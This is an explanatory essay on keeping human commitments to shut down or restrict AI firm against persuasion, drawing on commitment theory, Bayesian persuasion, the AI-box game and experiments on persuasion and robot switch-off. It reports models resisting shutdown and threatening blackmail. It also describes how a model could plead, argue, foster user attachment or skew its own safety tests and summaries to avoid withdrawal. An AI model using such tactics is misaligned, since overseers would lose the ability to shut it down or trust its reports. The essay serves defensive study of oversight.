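# Making human commitments to shut down or restrict AI hold up against persuasion

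## Why a promise to stop an AI may fail when it falls due

Companies that build AI, and governments that regulate it, sometimes promise to shut a system down or restrict its use if a stated danger appears. The danger may appear only months or years later, when colleagues, customers, competitors and possibly the system itself are urging the people who must act to carry on. Much of what is known about keeping such promises comes from older fields, including economics, philosophy, nuclear deterrence and law, which have long studied how to bind one's own future conduct.

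Suppose a company that sells access to a language model has publicly promised to test every three months whether the model can guide an untrained person through making a dangerous virus, and to withdraw the model within a day if it can. In the third year the model fails the test. The three executives who can order the withdrawal meet that evening. The head of sales points out that two hundred hospitals now depend on the model. An engineer recalls that the same test gave a wrong result the year before. Someone says that a rival will release a comparable model with fewer safeguards within weeks, so withdrawal will protect nobody. The model, which the engineers have asked to review the answers that made it fail, writes a clear memo arguing that everything in them is already in textbooks. Any of these points might be true, and by midnight the executives have agreed to postpone the withdrawal.

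The three executives are the *overseers*, the people with authority to stop or restrict an AI system. The failed test is a *tripwire*, an observable condition, fixed in advance, that calls for a set response when it occurs. The executives' postponement is an *override*, a decision to cancel or suspend a response that the rule requires. The executives were moved by *persuasion*, which means changing what an overseer believes or wants through argument, appeal or selected evidence rather than through force or technical evasion.

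The company published a promise. A *commitment* is a promise about one's own later action, together with whatever deters its maker from breaking it or makes breaking it impossible. It is *credible* when its maker and other people have good reason to expect that the maker will keep it. The company had only the prospect of some embarrassment to deter it from breaking its promise, and one evening's talk outweighed that. Money and Banking's *Time Consistency*, a primer on economic policy, similarly argues that a government's mere promise lacks credibility unless some mechanism deters later policymakers from going back on it. Such a mechanism is a *commitment device*, an arrangement made now that removes a later option or makes it less attractive.

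The example assumes that the model would shut down if the executives gave the order, which is a separate research question. In *The shutdown problem*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley (2024) describes the task as designing agents that shut down when someone presses a button, do not try to prevent or cause the pressing, and otherwise pursue goals competently. Jack Clark (2025) reported in *Import AI 414* that some OpenAI models avoided shutdown in tests by the group Palisade Research. The concern here is whether people will give the order when they should. In *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer (2026) observes that an AI that lets people switch it off helps only if they judge well when to do so and then act on that judgment, and neither is certain. Even an AI that would reliably shut down when told to can try to talk people out of telling it. Thornley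 counts promises and threats among the ways an agent might keep people from pressing its button.

### Ropes and wax

The classic story of a commitment device is in book 12 of Homer's *Odyssey*, quoted here in Samuel Butler's prose translation. Ulysses (Odysseus in the Greek) has to sail past the Sirens, whose song draws sailors to their deaths. Following the goddess Circe's advice on how to hear the song and live, he tells his crew to bind him to the mast, and to bind him tighter if he begs for release. He then stops their ears with wax. The Sirens tell him that a listener goes away "not only charmed, but wiser", because they know everything that is going to happen in the world. Ulysses frowns at his men to signal that they should free him, but two of them add more rope and the others keep rowing.

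The ropes stopped Ulysses from acting on the song he could hear, while the wax kept his crew, who were free to steer, from hearing it. Neither would have been enough alone, because the ropes held only as long as the men who could untie them were deaf. For the company, the equivalent of the ropes would be a withdrawal that the executives could debate but not cancel. The equivalent of the wax would be a rule that whoever decides on the withdrawal receives no messages from the model or the sales department. Both methods have drawbacks. Ulysses could not have swum to safety if the ship had struck a rock, and his crew would have missed true warnings as well as false ones.

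Economists have mostly studied commitments that restrict later choices, like the ropes that tied Ulysses to the mast. *Commitment Contracts* (Bryan, Karlan and Nelson, 2009) defines a commitment device as an arrangement that makes some of a person's later choices more expensive, "perhaps infinitely expensive", to help that person keep to a plan. A device is hard if breaking the plan carries a real penalty and soft if the only consequences are psychological. The definition excludes devices meant to influence other people, but a promise to stop an AI is usually meant both to bind those who make it and to influence rivals, regulators and the public. The political scientist Ignacio Sánchez-Cuenca (1997), in *Institutional commitments and democracy*, likewise identifies two mechanisms that make a commitment credible: eliminating options or attaching penalties to them. The wax in the ears of Ulysses'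 crew fits this scheme only if listening counts as an option, because it stopped them from hearing the Sirens but left them free to steer.

Sánchez-Cuenca also explains why organisations have trouble binding themselves. Their commitments consist of rules, which people can always override because they are not physical constraints. Article 79 of the German Basic Law prohibits changes to certain other articles, yet legislators could amend article 79 itself. An AI company's safety policy is weaker still, because the company that wrote it can usually rewrite it. The conditions that make it hard to go back on a commitment also make it hard to enter into one, so politicians are least likely to manage the firmest commitments.

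In *Ulysses Unbound*, the political economist Krzysztof Pelc (2026) asks graduate students how the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust, the one who gave the order or the one now pleading to be untied. In the poem, they have good reason to trust the first, because the goddess Circe told Ulysses what the Sirens are and he passed her warning on to the whole crew before the singing began. People overseeing an AI have no such informed source. Whoever wrote the company's tripwire was guessing about a model that did not yet exist, and the executives deciding at midnight whether to honor it know things that its author did not.

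Later in the same book, the crew make a promise without ropes or wax to help them keep it. They swear to leave the cattle on the sun-god's island alone and live on the food Circe gave them. Then the wind keeps them there for a month, and the food runs out. While Ulysses is away praying, Eurylochus, one of the two men who had tightened Ulysses' ropes, tells the others that starvation is the worst way to die, that they can build the god a fine temple if they ever get home, and that drowning would be quicker than starving. They kill the best of the cattle. Zeus destroys the ship, and only Ulysses survives.

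### Three reasons for breaking a promise

Three different kinds of reason to break the oath arose on that island at once. Hunger made the oath feel harder to keep. The food had run out, which the oath had not provided for. And a persuasive man wanted to eat the cattle. A promise to stop an AI can fail for any of these kinds of reason.

The most familiar reason is that costs known all along look bigger close up. Economists call it *time inconsistency* when people prefer one plan in advance and another when the time comes to act, and they model it with formulas that give extra weight to the present. The executives knew when they wrote their policy that a withdrawal would lose them hospital contracts. They have learned nothing new about that loss since, but it would now come this week instead of in some future year. Conitzer expects the same of people who run advanced AI, who may be tempted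 to keep reaping its benefits when they ought to turn it off.

The philosopher Bruno Verbeek (2007), in *Rational Self-Commitment*, follows Michael Bratman's work on planning and argues that plans are useful because they resist reconsideration, but that information which was not available before may be a reason to reopen them. Suppose the engineers discover that the test software had loaded the wrong model. The tripwire has then produced a *false alarm*, firing when the system is not dangerous, and withdrawing the system would burden the hospitals without protecting anyone. A commitment that forbade the executives to consider this would be a bad one.

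A promise may also fail because an interested party has changed what the overseers believe. The head of sales has targets to meet, a large customer does not want to rebuild its software, and the model may have goals that a shutdown would frustrate. Thornley notes that many goals give an agent a reason to prevent shutdown. Any of these parties can mislead the overseers without lying, for example with a memo that discusses twenty harmless answers and omits a harmful one.

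The remedies for these failures conflict. Penalties and removed options work well against time inconsistency, because the facts are the same as when the overseers made the promise and only their resolve has weakened. Overseers need some way to reopen the decision if new information arrives, but an interested persuader is a reason to keep it closed, or at least to control who gets a hearing. Much of the difficulty in designing a stop arises because an interested party will try to exploit any provision for new information.

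An overseer's change of mind about stopping an AI would matter less if overseers could tell whether they had learned something or had just been talked into it. Bryan and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a runner, Rachel, who signs a contract before a ten-mile training run to pay a friend $1,000 if she walks. Before the run she thinks the benefit of running exceeds the cost, but on the road she thinks the opposite. The contract will keep her running if the cost, as she then sees it, exceeds the benefit by less than $1,000. Whether the contract does her any good depends on whether the true benefit exceeds the true cost, and her conflicting judgments do not settle that. Her knowledge of the pain is fresher on the road, and she may have forgotten how bad it gets when she signed the contract.

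For the executives, B is the harm that a withdrawal prevents and C is what they lose by it. When they made the promise they judged B to be greater than C, but by midnight they judged it to be smaller. They may have learned that the model's answers were harmless, in which case B was always low, or someone may have persuaded them to lower their estimate when B itself had not changed. They cannot tell which by introspection, because in both cases they heard a reason, found it convincing and changed their minds.

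Some checks can help the executives weigh arguments for breaking the promise. If they could have written a consideration down on the day of the promise, such as a rival's likely release, it is not new, however forcefully somebody presents it now. A claim that a person with no stake can confirm by another route, such as which model the software loaded, deserves more weight than one that rests on its author's word. But these checks become less reliable as the persuader becomes more capable than the people it addresses. The executives cannot judge the virology themselves, so they rely on the memo. It comes from their best-informed source, but that source is the system they are discussing withdrawing, which has a stake in the decision.

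Overseers can still have good reason to bind themselves without believing that their later judgment will be wrong. Verbeek argues that grounds to distrust it are enough. He contrasts Ulysses with an eleven-year-old boy who finds girls "yucky" but expects to want their company soon. The boy should not swear off girls, because he expects his values to change and has no reason to think his judgment will fail. Overseers who will decide in a hurry, with contracts at stake and an advocate whose skill they cannot gauge, look more like Ulysses.

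An executive who can be argued out of withdrawing a model can also be argued out of a resolution not to discuss the matter. The philosopher Richard Holton has defended the view that a resolution combines an intention to do something with a second intention not to let the first be deflected. *Reconsidering Resolutions* (2016) objects that the second intention is as open to temptation as the first.

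### The AI-box experiment

The best-known test of whether resolve alone can withstand a determined persuader is a game that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, played twice in 2002. One proposal for handling an AI more intelligent than any human was to seal it in hardware that let it communicate only with its programmers, who would release it only once they were convinced it was safe. Yudkowsky argued that such an AI would talk them into releasing it, and people replied that they could always say no. He therefore offered to play the AI in a private text chat of at least two hours, and to pay if he failed to get out. His opponent, the "gatekeeper", could resolve as firmly and as far in advance as they liked to keep him in. Nathan Russell, who played for $10 in March, and David McFadzean, who played for $20 in July, both let him out.

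After the second game, Yudkowsky wrote down rules for future ones. The AI player may not offer real bribes or make real threats, and a release counts only if the gatekeeper grants it knowingly and voluntarily. The gatekeeper may resist by any means, including refusing without giving reasons, but has to keep talking until the time is up. If the gatekeeper asks to test the AI or inspect its code, the AI player supplies the results, so the gatekeeper is in about the same position as the executives with their memo. Neither side may reveal anything except the outcome unless both consent. Yudkowsky wants this secrecy because he expects sceptics who read a transcript to say that this particular argument would not have worked on them.

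The secrecy is also the main reason why the game proves so little. Nobody outside can check what the winning arguments were, or whether they would move a person with something real to lose, since the stakes were trivial. The gatekeepers may have given in for reasons unrelated to the imagined AI, such as making other people take the danger more seriously. Yudkowsky's stated policy was to play only people who advocated boxing and said that they could not imagine being persuaded, so his opponents were not a representative sample of overseers. He later played three more games for larger sums, won the first, lost the other two and stopped. Other people have tried it since, with mixed results. One player reported three wins and three losses as the AI, and *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* is a gatekeeper's account. Yudkowsky calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence".

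The rules also remove nearly every protection that a real organisation could give the gatekeeper. One person holds sole authority, may not consult friends, must keep listening, and loses a few dollars by giving in. So the game cannot show that overseers with better protections would fail, and in the two games that Yudkowsky lost, the gatekeepers held out even without them.

It does count against the claim that a person who has made up their mind can be sure of holding out. Two people believed something close to that, yet gave in to a human persuader communicating by text. Controlled experiments are needed to measure how often this happens and to whom. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) used actual AI systems as the persuaders.

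## How an AI system can influence the people who decide on shutdown

An AI system can argue with the people who decide whether to shut it down, plead with them, or supply the evidence they rely on. It can also become so useful or well liked that other people plead on its behalf. In some tests, AI models have threatened to blackmail people who planned to replace them, but that is coercion rather than persuasion.

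### Argument

Researchers have measured argument more thoroughly than the other methods. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, by Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues, reports four experiments run on 6,923 online participants between October 2025 and May 2026. In three of the experiments, each participant rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with either an AI model or a human persuader, and then rated their agreement again. Conversations typically lasted 14 minutes, and the researchers did not tell participants which kind of partner they had. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic so that the researchers could subtract any change caused by chatting alone.

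The AI models moved opinion further than any group of people did, including experienced debaters and canvassers. All 56 debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the proposals, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for a top prize of £1,000. The 19 canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations of this kind.

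| Persuader | Number | Average rise in agreement, compared with the control group (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 132 | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 |
| AI models | 6 | about 13 |

An executive whose support for withdrawing a model drops 13 points, from 80 to 67, will probably still withdraw it. But 48% of participants who initially opposed a proposal supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a person, depending on the group of persuaders.

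In the fourth experiment, participants talked either to an AI or to canvassers from a firm that had spent seven years raising funds for Save the Children, and then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised the average gift by about 7 pence and the AI by about 21 pence.

To find out where the AI's advantage came from, the researchers coached human debaters and limited the length and speed of the AI's replies. They gave 43 of the debaters eight hours with a tool that showed what the AI would have written at each point in their earlier conversations, but the debaters improved too little to rule out chance. Limiting the AI had a much larger effect. It normally replied within a second and wrote 294 words on average. When the researchers held it to about 50 words and delayed its replies by a minute and a half, it did no better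 than the coached debaters. It also made only about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and across all the groups the number of claims closely predicted how far opinion moved. Inaccurate claims were associated with about as much persuasion as accurate ones, and participants who heard a larger share of falsehoods were hardly more likely to think that their partner had made things up.

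An organisation could apply the same handicap by limiting how much a model may submit to its overseers, and how fast. The model would then still be about as persuasive as a champion debater. A milder limit may achieve nothing. *Just the Facts* (2026) tested whether AI could talk people out of conspiracy theories. Instructing the AI to be brief halved its output to about 590 words per conversation and cut the number of claims it made by a third, but did not detectably reduce its effect.

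In the same experiment, telling participants beforehand that the AI would try to persuade them did not detectably help them resist either. Knowing that a model has a stake in their decision may therefore do little to protect overseers. However, the AI in this experiment was arguing against conspiracy theories, and a warning is no reason to reject a good argument. A warning might help more against a misleading one. Teaching people about AI also seems to help, according to *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026).

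Most of the persuasion wore off. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues had 2,782 of their participants rate the policy proposals again, typically ten months after the conversation. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision after four and a half months.

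This fading would come too late to help executives who decide at midnight. It suggests they should wait before deciding, but the follow-up does not show how much of the effect disappears overnight or within a week. Waiting protects the public only if the model is switched off in the meantime.

### Slow influence from a model in daily use

People who run AI systems also use them every day, which gives a model months to influence them. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested this kind of slow influence on 3,160 people in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They randomly assigned participants to three groups for eight weeks. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. The other two used an ordinary chatbot, and one of these groups then had a single, openly persuasive conversation.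 The covert arguments shifted opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The open conversation shifted it by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger AI persuasion poses to democracies, since a chatbot cannot force anyone to sit through an argument. Tadepalli (2026) similarly argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that every political campaign and intelligence agency can now use highly persuasive AI, yet there is no evidence that it has succeeded outside studies.

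A voter can close the chat window, but an overseer who is about to withdraw an important system may think it only fair and careful to hear the case for keeping it. The three executives, for example, asked for the model's memo. Organisations can therefore do much to limit open persuasion by deciding in advance whether their overseers will discuss the decision with the system at all.

The small effect of covert persuasion is less reassuring for overseers than for voters. The chatbot argued only when its user raised the policy, and most people probably rarely discuss economic policy with a chatbot. Engineers who use a model to help test that same model discuss its safety with it all day, which gives it more chances to argue.

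### Control of the evidence

Overseers who refuse to talk to a model can still be influenced by it if they read reports it helped produce. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, in effect from July 2026) is the AI company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. In it, the company warns that once AI systems can do the work of large, first-rate research teams, they might do much of the research and analysis behind risk assessments and might also be very good at deception and at manipulating evidence. The company recommends "very high evidentiary standards" for such assessments and a careful look at whether AI systems have tampered with much of the key evidence.

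The problem could start before AI reaches that stage. Elsewhere in the policy, Anthropic notes that AI systems used heavily inside AI companies may have the opportunity to manipulate their successors' training and the evidence about their own safety.

An AI system can influence a shutdown decision without arguing with anyone if it controls the information that the decision-makers receive. Suppose a company has promised to withdraw its model if the model fails a quarterly virus test, but lets the model draft the questions, grade the answers and summarise the results for the executives. The model could leave out the kind of question that it answers most dangerously, grade doubtful answers as harmless, or mention the one alarming result only on page forty. The executives would then see a pass and keep the model running without breaking their promise. The commitment would fail even if they could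 have resisted every argument for postponing the withdrawal, because they would not know that there was a decision to make.

A model that selects true results to reassure its overseers is persuading them. Altering the test logs would be technical evasion, and so would behaving well only because it had noticed the test. The overseers would receive much the same report in each case, so they need some evidence that has not passed through the model. For example, a few people could write and grade a sample of the test questions by hand and compare their results with the model's summary.

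Anthropic's warning is a forecast, not a finding about any existing system. It also appears among recommendations for the whole industry, which the company says it cannot commit to following on its own. The company's own plans include a state it calls "eyes on everything", in which it would log all critical AI development and have AI search the logs for worrying behaviour by staff and AI systems. Using AI may be the only way to read so many logs, but an alarm about one model would then depend on another model, or on that same model.

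### Pleas

A plea can work without any argument or evidence. In *Daisy, Daisy, Give me your answer do!* (Bartneck, van der Hoek and colleagues, 2007), people played a code-breaking game for eight minutes with the iCat, a talking desktop robot with a movable face. The robot gave either clever or stupid advice and was either agreeable or pushy. Participants knew before the game that they would have to switch it off afterwards, and that this would permanently erase its memory and personality. The experimenter left the room before the game and later gave the order by walkie-talkie to switch the robot off. The robot then began to beg, and its speech slowed as the participant turned the dial and sped up if they turned it back. Nobody repeated the order or urged participants to comply.

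All 38 participants in the final analysis switched the robot off. They took 34.5 seconds on average when it had been clever and agreeable, and 11.8 seconds when it had been neither. The American public broadcaster WGBH (2013) later described participants who apologised to the robot and told it that it had to be switched off, but still waited a while before doing it. Every robot begged, so the results cannot show how much the begging delayed people. Each version of the robot also had only 8 to 11 participants, and the researchers advise great care in interpreting the results.

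Horstmann, Bock and colleagues (2018), in *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants...*, compared a robot that objected to being switched off with one that kept quiet. Their 85 participants, nearly all students, spent about ten minutes planning a week and playing a question game with Nao, a small humanoid robot that an experimenter secretly controlled from another room. The robot joked and talked about itself with some participants and was businesslike with others. A voice from a loudspeaker then told participants they could switch the robot off if they liked. For about half of them, the robot cried "No! Please do not switch me off!" and added that it was afraid of the dark.

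Of the 43 people who heard this plea, 13 left the robot on, compared with 1 of the 42 who didn't hear it. People who switched the robot off took 10.0 seconds on average after the plea and 4.7 seconds without it. When the researchers asked the 14 people who had left it on why they did so, eight wrote that they had felt sorry for it, and six that they had not wanted to act against its will. A few thought that the choice was theirs or wondered what the robot would do next.

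The robot's friendliness made no significant difference to whether people switched it off. But the plea slowed people down far more when the robot had been businesslike. They took an average of 14.4 seconds to switch off a businesslike robot that pleaded and 4.3 seconds when it did not plead. For a chatty robot, the averages were 6.2 and 5.1 seconds. Horstmann and colleagues suggest that people struggled to make sense of an emotional outburst from such an impersonal machine. If so, a company cannot make its system easy to switch off simply by giving it a dry manner. Participants with strongly negative attitudes to robots took about as long to switch it off whether it pleaded or not.

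Everyone in Bartneck's experiment switched the robot off, but almost a third of the people who heard the robot's plea in Horstmann's experiment did not. Bartneck's participants knew from the start that they would have to switch the robot off and were ordered to do it, while Horstmann's received an unexpected invitation. This difference may mean that deciding in advance protects people against a plea, but the experiments also used different robots, games and participants, so the comparison is only suggestive.

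Orders can overcome pity for a robot. Horstmann and colleagues describe an experiment by Bartneck, modelled on Stanley Milgram's obedience studies, in which an experimenter urged participants to give a robot increasingly strong electric shocks. All of them gave the maximum shock, although they showed compassion for the robot. In a company, however, staff might be ordered to leave an AI system running.

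Participants in the switching-off experiments had no reason to think the robot was dangerous, and little depended on what they did. An overseer whose AI system had failed a virus test would have a far better reason to shut it down, and far more to lose. The share of people who gave in to Horstmann's robot is therefore a poor guide to how often overseers would give in.

### Attachment and dependence

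If ten minutes with a robot can make people protective of it, months of daily conversation with a chatbot might have a stronger effect. In August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed an older model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT. Many users were furious. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes by a user who had relied on GPT-4o through anxiety and depression. Within days, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would bring the model back. It soon made GPT-4o available by default to all paying users, and VentureBeat reported that Altman had promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal.

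In this case users did the persuading, for various reasons. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) found signs of emotional attachment, such as companionship, in 402 of 1,482 posts from the protest. Other users complained that they had lost their freedom to choose or that the change had disrupted their work, and one called the removal without notice "a huge blow to business". The protest also became an organised campaign. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) sorted a much larger collection of posts by theme and counted 6,262 about collective action and 5,566 about users' rights and the governance of AI.

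*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites one researcher's warning that a model tuned to its users' emotions can lead them to oppose its withdrawal, which would make their attachment itself a safety problem. This could happen even if the model had no wish to survive, because users who enjoyed its company could oppose the withdrawal on their own.

OpenAI's second attempt to remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT succeeded despite another user revolt, which Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Fortune*. OpenAI (2026) had announced on January 29 that the model would leave on February 13. Developers could still use it through OpenAI's programming interface, according to *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

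OpenAI said it had restored GPT-4o after the first attempt because some paying users needed more time to move their work to another model and preferred GPT-4o's warmth. In the six months before the second attempt, it improved the personality of its newer models and let users adjust how warm and enthusiastic those models were. By January, only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o on any given day.

A withdrawal for safety reasons would probably look more like the first attempt than the second. It would come suddenly, while people still depended on the system and before anyone had prepared a substitute. If a company had promised its customers plenty of notice, it would also have to break that promise to keep a commitment to withdraw a dangerous model within a day. The company in the virus example could reduce the pressure by keeping an older, safer model ready for the hospitals.

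OpenAI was replacing a product, not responding to a tripwire, and it had not promised to keep GPT-4o switched off, so it gave up little by restoring the model. A company that had published evidence that its model was dangerous might resist customers' demands for longer, and some customers might stop asking for the model back.

### Overseers with a rule to follow

None of the participants in these experiments had the job of overseeing an AI. Hackenburg and colleagues mention human auditors among the people a misaligned AI might persuade, but they tested members of the public, paid about £12 an hour. Real overseers would have training and responsibility, which might make them harder to persuade. Knowledge of the subject may also help a little. The AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among participants who knew less about the policy in question and 5.4 among those who knew more. But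 an overseer could face a large loss for holding out, such as two hundred hospital contracts, and these participants did not.

A more direct experiment would recruit people who oversee AI systems for a living and have them agree in writing to withdraw a model if it fails a specified test. After the model failed, some of the overseers would discuss the result with a frontier model (one of the most capable available) instructed to argue against withdrawal, while others would see only the test report. Researchers would also need a group that talked to the same frontier model without having agreed to any rule, because otherwise they couldn't tell whether the rule made a difference.

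Some of the failed tests in such an experiment should be false alarms. Otherwise overseers who ignored everything they heard would score best, though in practice they would withdraw harmless systems as readily as dangerous ones. The experiment should measure whether overseers cancel the withdrawal when the alarm is false and carry it out when the danger is real. To judge that fairly, the researchers would have to decide before the experiment how much evidence should be enough to keep a model running.

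## Deciding in advance how much evidence it takes to continue

If overseers decide how much evidence it takes to continue before they see any, and announce it, anyone who wants to persuade them has to aim for that standard, so a stricter standard can bring better evidence. Economists study this with models in which the persuader cannot lie and the listener never tires, panics or reasons badly. Even in these models, the listener can gain by limiting in advance how she will respond to evidence.

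### A test designed to persuade

The standard model comes from *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011). In its example, a prosecutor chooses how to investigate a case and a judge decides whether to convict. The same numbers can describe a company that wants to keep its AI system running, whether or not it is safe, and a regulator who can stop it. Of every 100 systems, 30 are safe and 70 are dangerous, and both sides know this. The regulator thinks it equally bad to stop a safe system and to let a dangerous one run, so she lets a system run if the probability that it is safe is at least 0.5. Without further evidence the probability is 0.3, so she stops it. The company designs the safety test but has to report the result honestly.

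A perfect test would pass only the 30 safe systems out of 100. The company can get more systems approved with a less accurate test that passes all 30 safe systems and 30 of the dangerous ones, perhaps because it leaves out the hardest questions. Half of the 60 systems that pass are safe, so a pass raises the probability of safety to exactly 0.5, which is enough for the regulator to let a system run. She knows how and why the company designed the test, and she reasons correctly, but she still approves 60 systems while knowing that only 30 of the 100 are safe.

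The company cannot get more than 60% of its systems approved. A test result may raise or lower a rational listener's belief that a system is safe, but her possible beliefs after the test, weighted by their probabilities, must average out to her belief before it. Here, a 60% chance of 0.5 and a 40% chance of 0 average to 0.3. If a larger number of dangerous systems passed, a pass would leave her belief below 0.5 and would not persuade her. The largest share of systems that the company can get approved is the prior probability of safety divided by the standard, or 0.3 / 0.5 in this case.

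The test does not make the regulator right more often. If she ignores it and stops everything, she is right about the 70 dangerous systems. If she follows it, she is right about the 30 safe systems she lets run and the 40 dangerous ones she stops, which is also 70. In *Resisting Persuasion*, Tsakas, Tsakas and Xefteris (2017) use the same numbers for a regulator facing lobbyists, and observe that persuasion changes which mistakes she makes but not how many.

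Suppose that, before the company designs its test, she commits to stopping any system whose probability of safety is below 0.9. The easy test no longer gets anything approved. The company's best choice is a test that all the safe systems still pass but only one in 21 dangerous systems does. The share of systems she approves falls to a third, and the number of dangerous systems she lets run falls from 30 to about 3.3 per 100 systems.

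| Probability of safety required | Systems approved, of 100 | Dangerous systems approved | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60 | 30 | 70 |
| 0.9 | 33.3 | 3.3 | 96.7 |
| 0.99 | 30.3 | 0.3 | 99.7 |

The regulator gains from committing to 0.9 because it is stricter than the standard she would apply if she simply did what seemed best after seeing the result. Suppose a more cautious regulator thinks that letting a dangerous system run is nine times as bad as stopping a safe one. Even without a commitment, she would need a 0.9 probability that a system is safe before she wanted to continue. If the company gives her the 0.9 test, she approves 3.3 dangerous systems along with 30 safe ones. The harm from the dangerous systems, counted nine times over, equals the harm from needlessly stopping the 30 safe ones, so she is no better off than if she had stopped everything. To gain, she would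 have to commit to a threshold above 0.9.

*Rules and Commitment in Communication* (Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego, 2022) reports laboratory experiments on such models with human participants. When a rational receiver needed stronger evidence, a large share of senders chose a test close to the one theory predicts. A smaller but significant share chose one that would have satisfied only a receiver with a lower standard. Real persuaders would therefore probably respond to a stricter standard, though some would misjudge it and safe systems would be stopped as a result.

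### How strict the standard should be

The regulator in the example stops systems by default, but overseers of a system already in use may well let it run by default. If 60 of the 100 systems were safe, a regulator with a standard of 0.5 would let them all run without evidence. The company would then do best not to test, and all 40 dangerous systems would run. If she committed to a standard of 0.9 instead, the company would have to produce evidence, and she would approve about 67 systems, fewer than seven of them dangerous. Bergemann, Gan and Li (2023) prove in *Managing Persuasion Robustly* that a listener who merely acts on her updated belief can, in the worst case, lose the entire value of full information in this way.

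The table's apparent support for a standard close to certainty depends on the assumption that the company can make its test as accurate as it likes. If even the best feasible test falls short of the standard, no result can win approval. Suppose the best test anyone can build still passes a tenth of the dangerous systems. A system that passes then has a probability of about 0.81 of being safe. A regulator who had committed to a standard of 0.9 would stop every system, including the 30 safe ones, and judge 70 correctly. With a standard of 0.8, she would have judged 92 or 93 correctly. *Screening for Choice Sets* (2026) analyses a regulator's problem of this kind, in which only the persuader knows how accurate a test can be.

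Bergemann and colleagues find the same weakness in a rule that punishes the persuader for choosing anything except the best available test. The rule works perfectly if the listener knows which tests are available, but can work very badly if she does not. They recommend a quota instead, in which she fixes in advance how many cases to approve and uses the evidence only to choose which ones. In one of their examples, a chief executive dismisses a tenth of every division whatever the managers' evaluations show. A manager who cannot change the number has no reason to make his evaluations less informative, as long as he cares at least a little about keeping the right people. A quota needs many cases, so a regulator judging a hundred AI systems could use one, but three executives judging a single model could not. The regulator would still have to approve her fixed number even in a year when every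 system was dangerous.

Testing also costs money, and a persuader who expects to fail may stop paying for it. Henry and Ottaviani (2019), in *Research and the Approval Process*, model this with drug approval in mind. When research is free, an evaluator who commits herself to a standard gets full information and makes no mistakes. When research is costly, the company abandons promising drugs too early. An uncommitted evaluator makes this worse, because she pays nothing for the research and the company foresees that she will keep asking for more. She does best by committing to a lower standard than she would otherwise hold out for, and the company gains too. Similarly, an AI company that expected its regulator to find fault with every result would have little reason to invest in good tests.

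A regulator might not be able to rule out approving a system at 0.6, but she could attach a penalty to approval, for example by publicly promising to stop the system. Tsakas and colleagues studied such penalties, and their main result is easy to check with the numbers above. Suppose a correct decision is worth 1 to her and the penalty for approval is 0.8. She will then approve only at 0.9 or more, because at 0.9 approval is worth 0.9 minus 0.8, the same 0.1 as stopping the system. The company supplies the better test, and she is right about 96.7 systems. But she loses 0.8 on each of 33.3 approvals, or 26.7 in all, which leaves her with 70.

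Everyone else gains from her better decisions, so the public may want her to face such a penalty even though she has no reason of her own to accept it. Tsakas and colleagues found that she can gain too if the penalty is uncertain. In their example, a regulator asks for legal advice that may or may not attach a penalty to approval, and the lobbyists have to commission their report before the advice arrives. The lobbyists provide strong evidence in case the advice goes against them, while the regulator incurs the penalty only some of the time.

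### When a listener gains nothing by committing

Persuaders often offer assurances instead of tests. The economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel (1982) introduced the standard model of *cheap talk*, in which a speaker can say anything without penalty, whatever he knows. If a company wants approval in every case, it will call its system safe in every case. A rational regulator learns nothing from this, so her estimate stays at 0.3 and she stops the system. Cheap talk can inform her only if the company's interests partly match hers. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that, with a rational listener, a persuader who controls the test does at least as well as he could with any other kind of communication, so assurances could not have won the company more than 60 approvals. The people in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, who shifted their views after reading text for a few minutes, were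 evidently not rational in the sense these models assume.

Existing evidence that the persuader can withhold but not forge falls between a test and an assurance. *A study in the pragmatics of persuasion* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2006) describes a listener who wants to accept a request if at least three of five facts support it. Each fact is as likely to support the request as not. The speaker knows all five but has time to show only two. If the listener accepts any two supporting facts, she makes a mistake in 10 of the 32 equally likely cases, those in which exactly two facts support the request. She makes fewer mistakes if she divides the facts beforehand into a group of three and a group of two, and accepts only two supporting facts from the same group. A speaker with at least three supporting facts always has such a pair, while a speaker with only two has one in 4 of the 10 cases.

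A listener benefits from deciding in advance what will persuade her, and she does not need anything to force her to keep to that decision. Glazer and Rubinstein prove that when the decision is yes or no and the number of possible cases is finite, the best rule she could commit to is one she would still be willing to follow after hearing the speaker.

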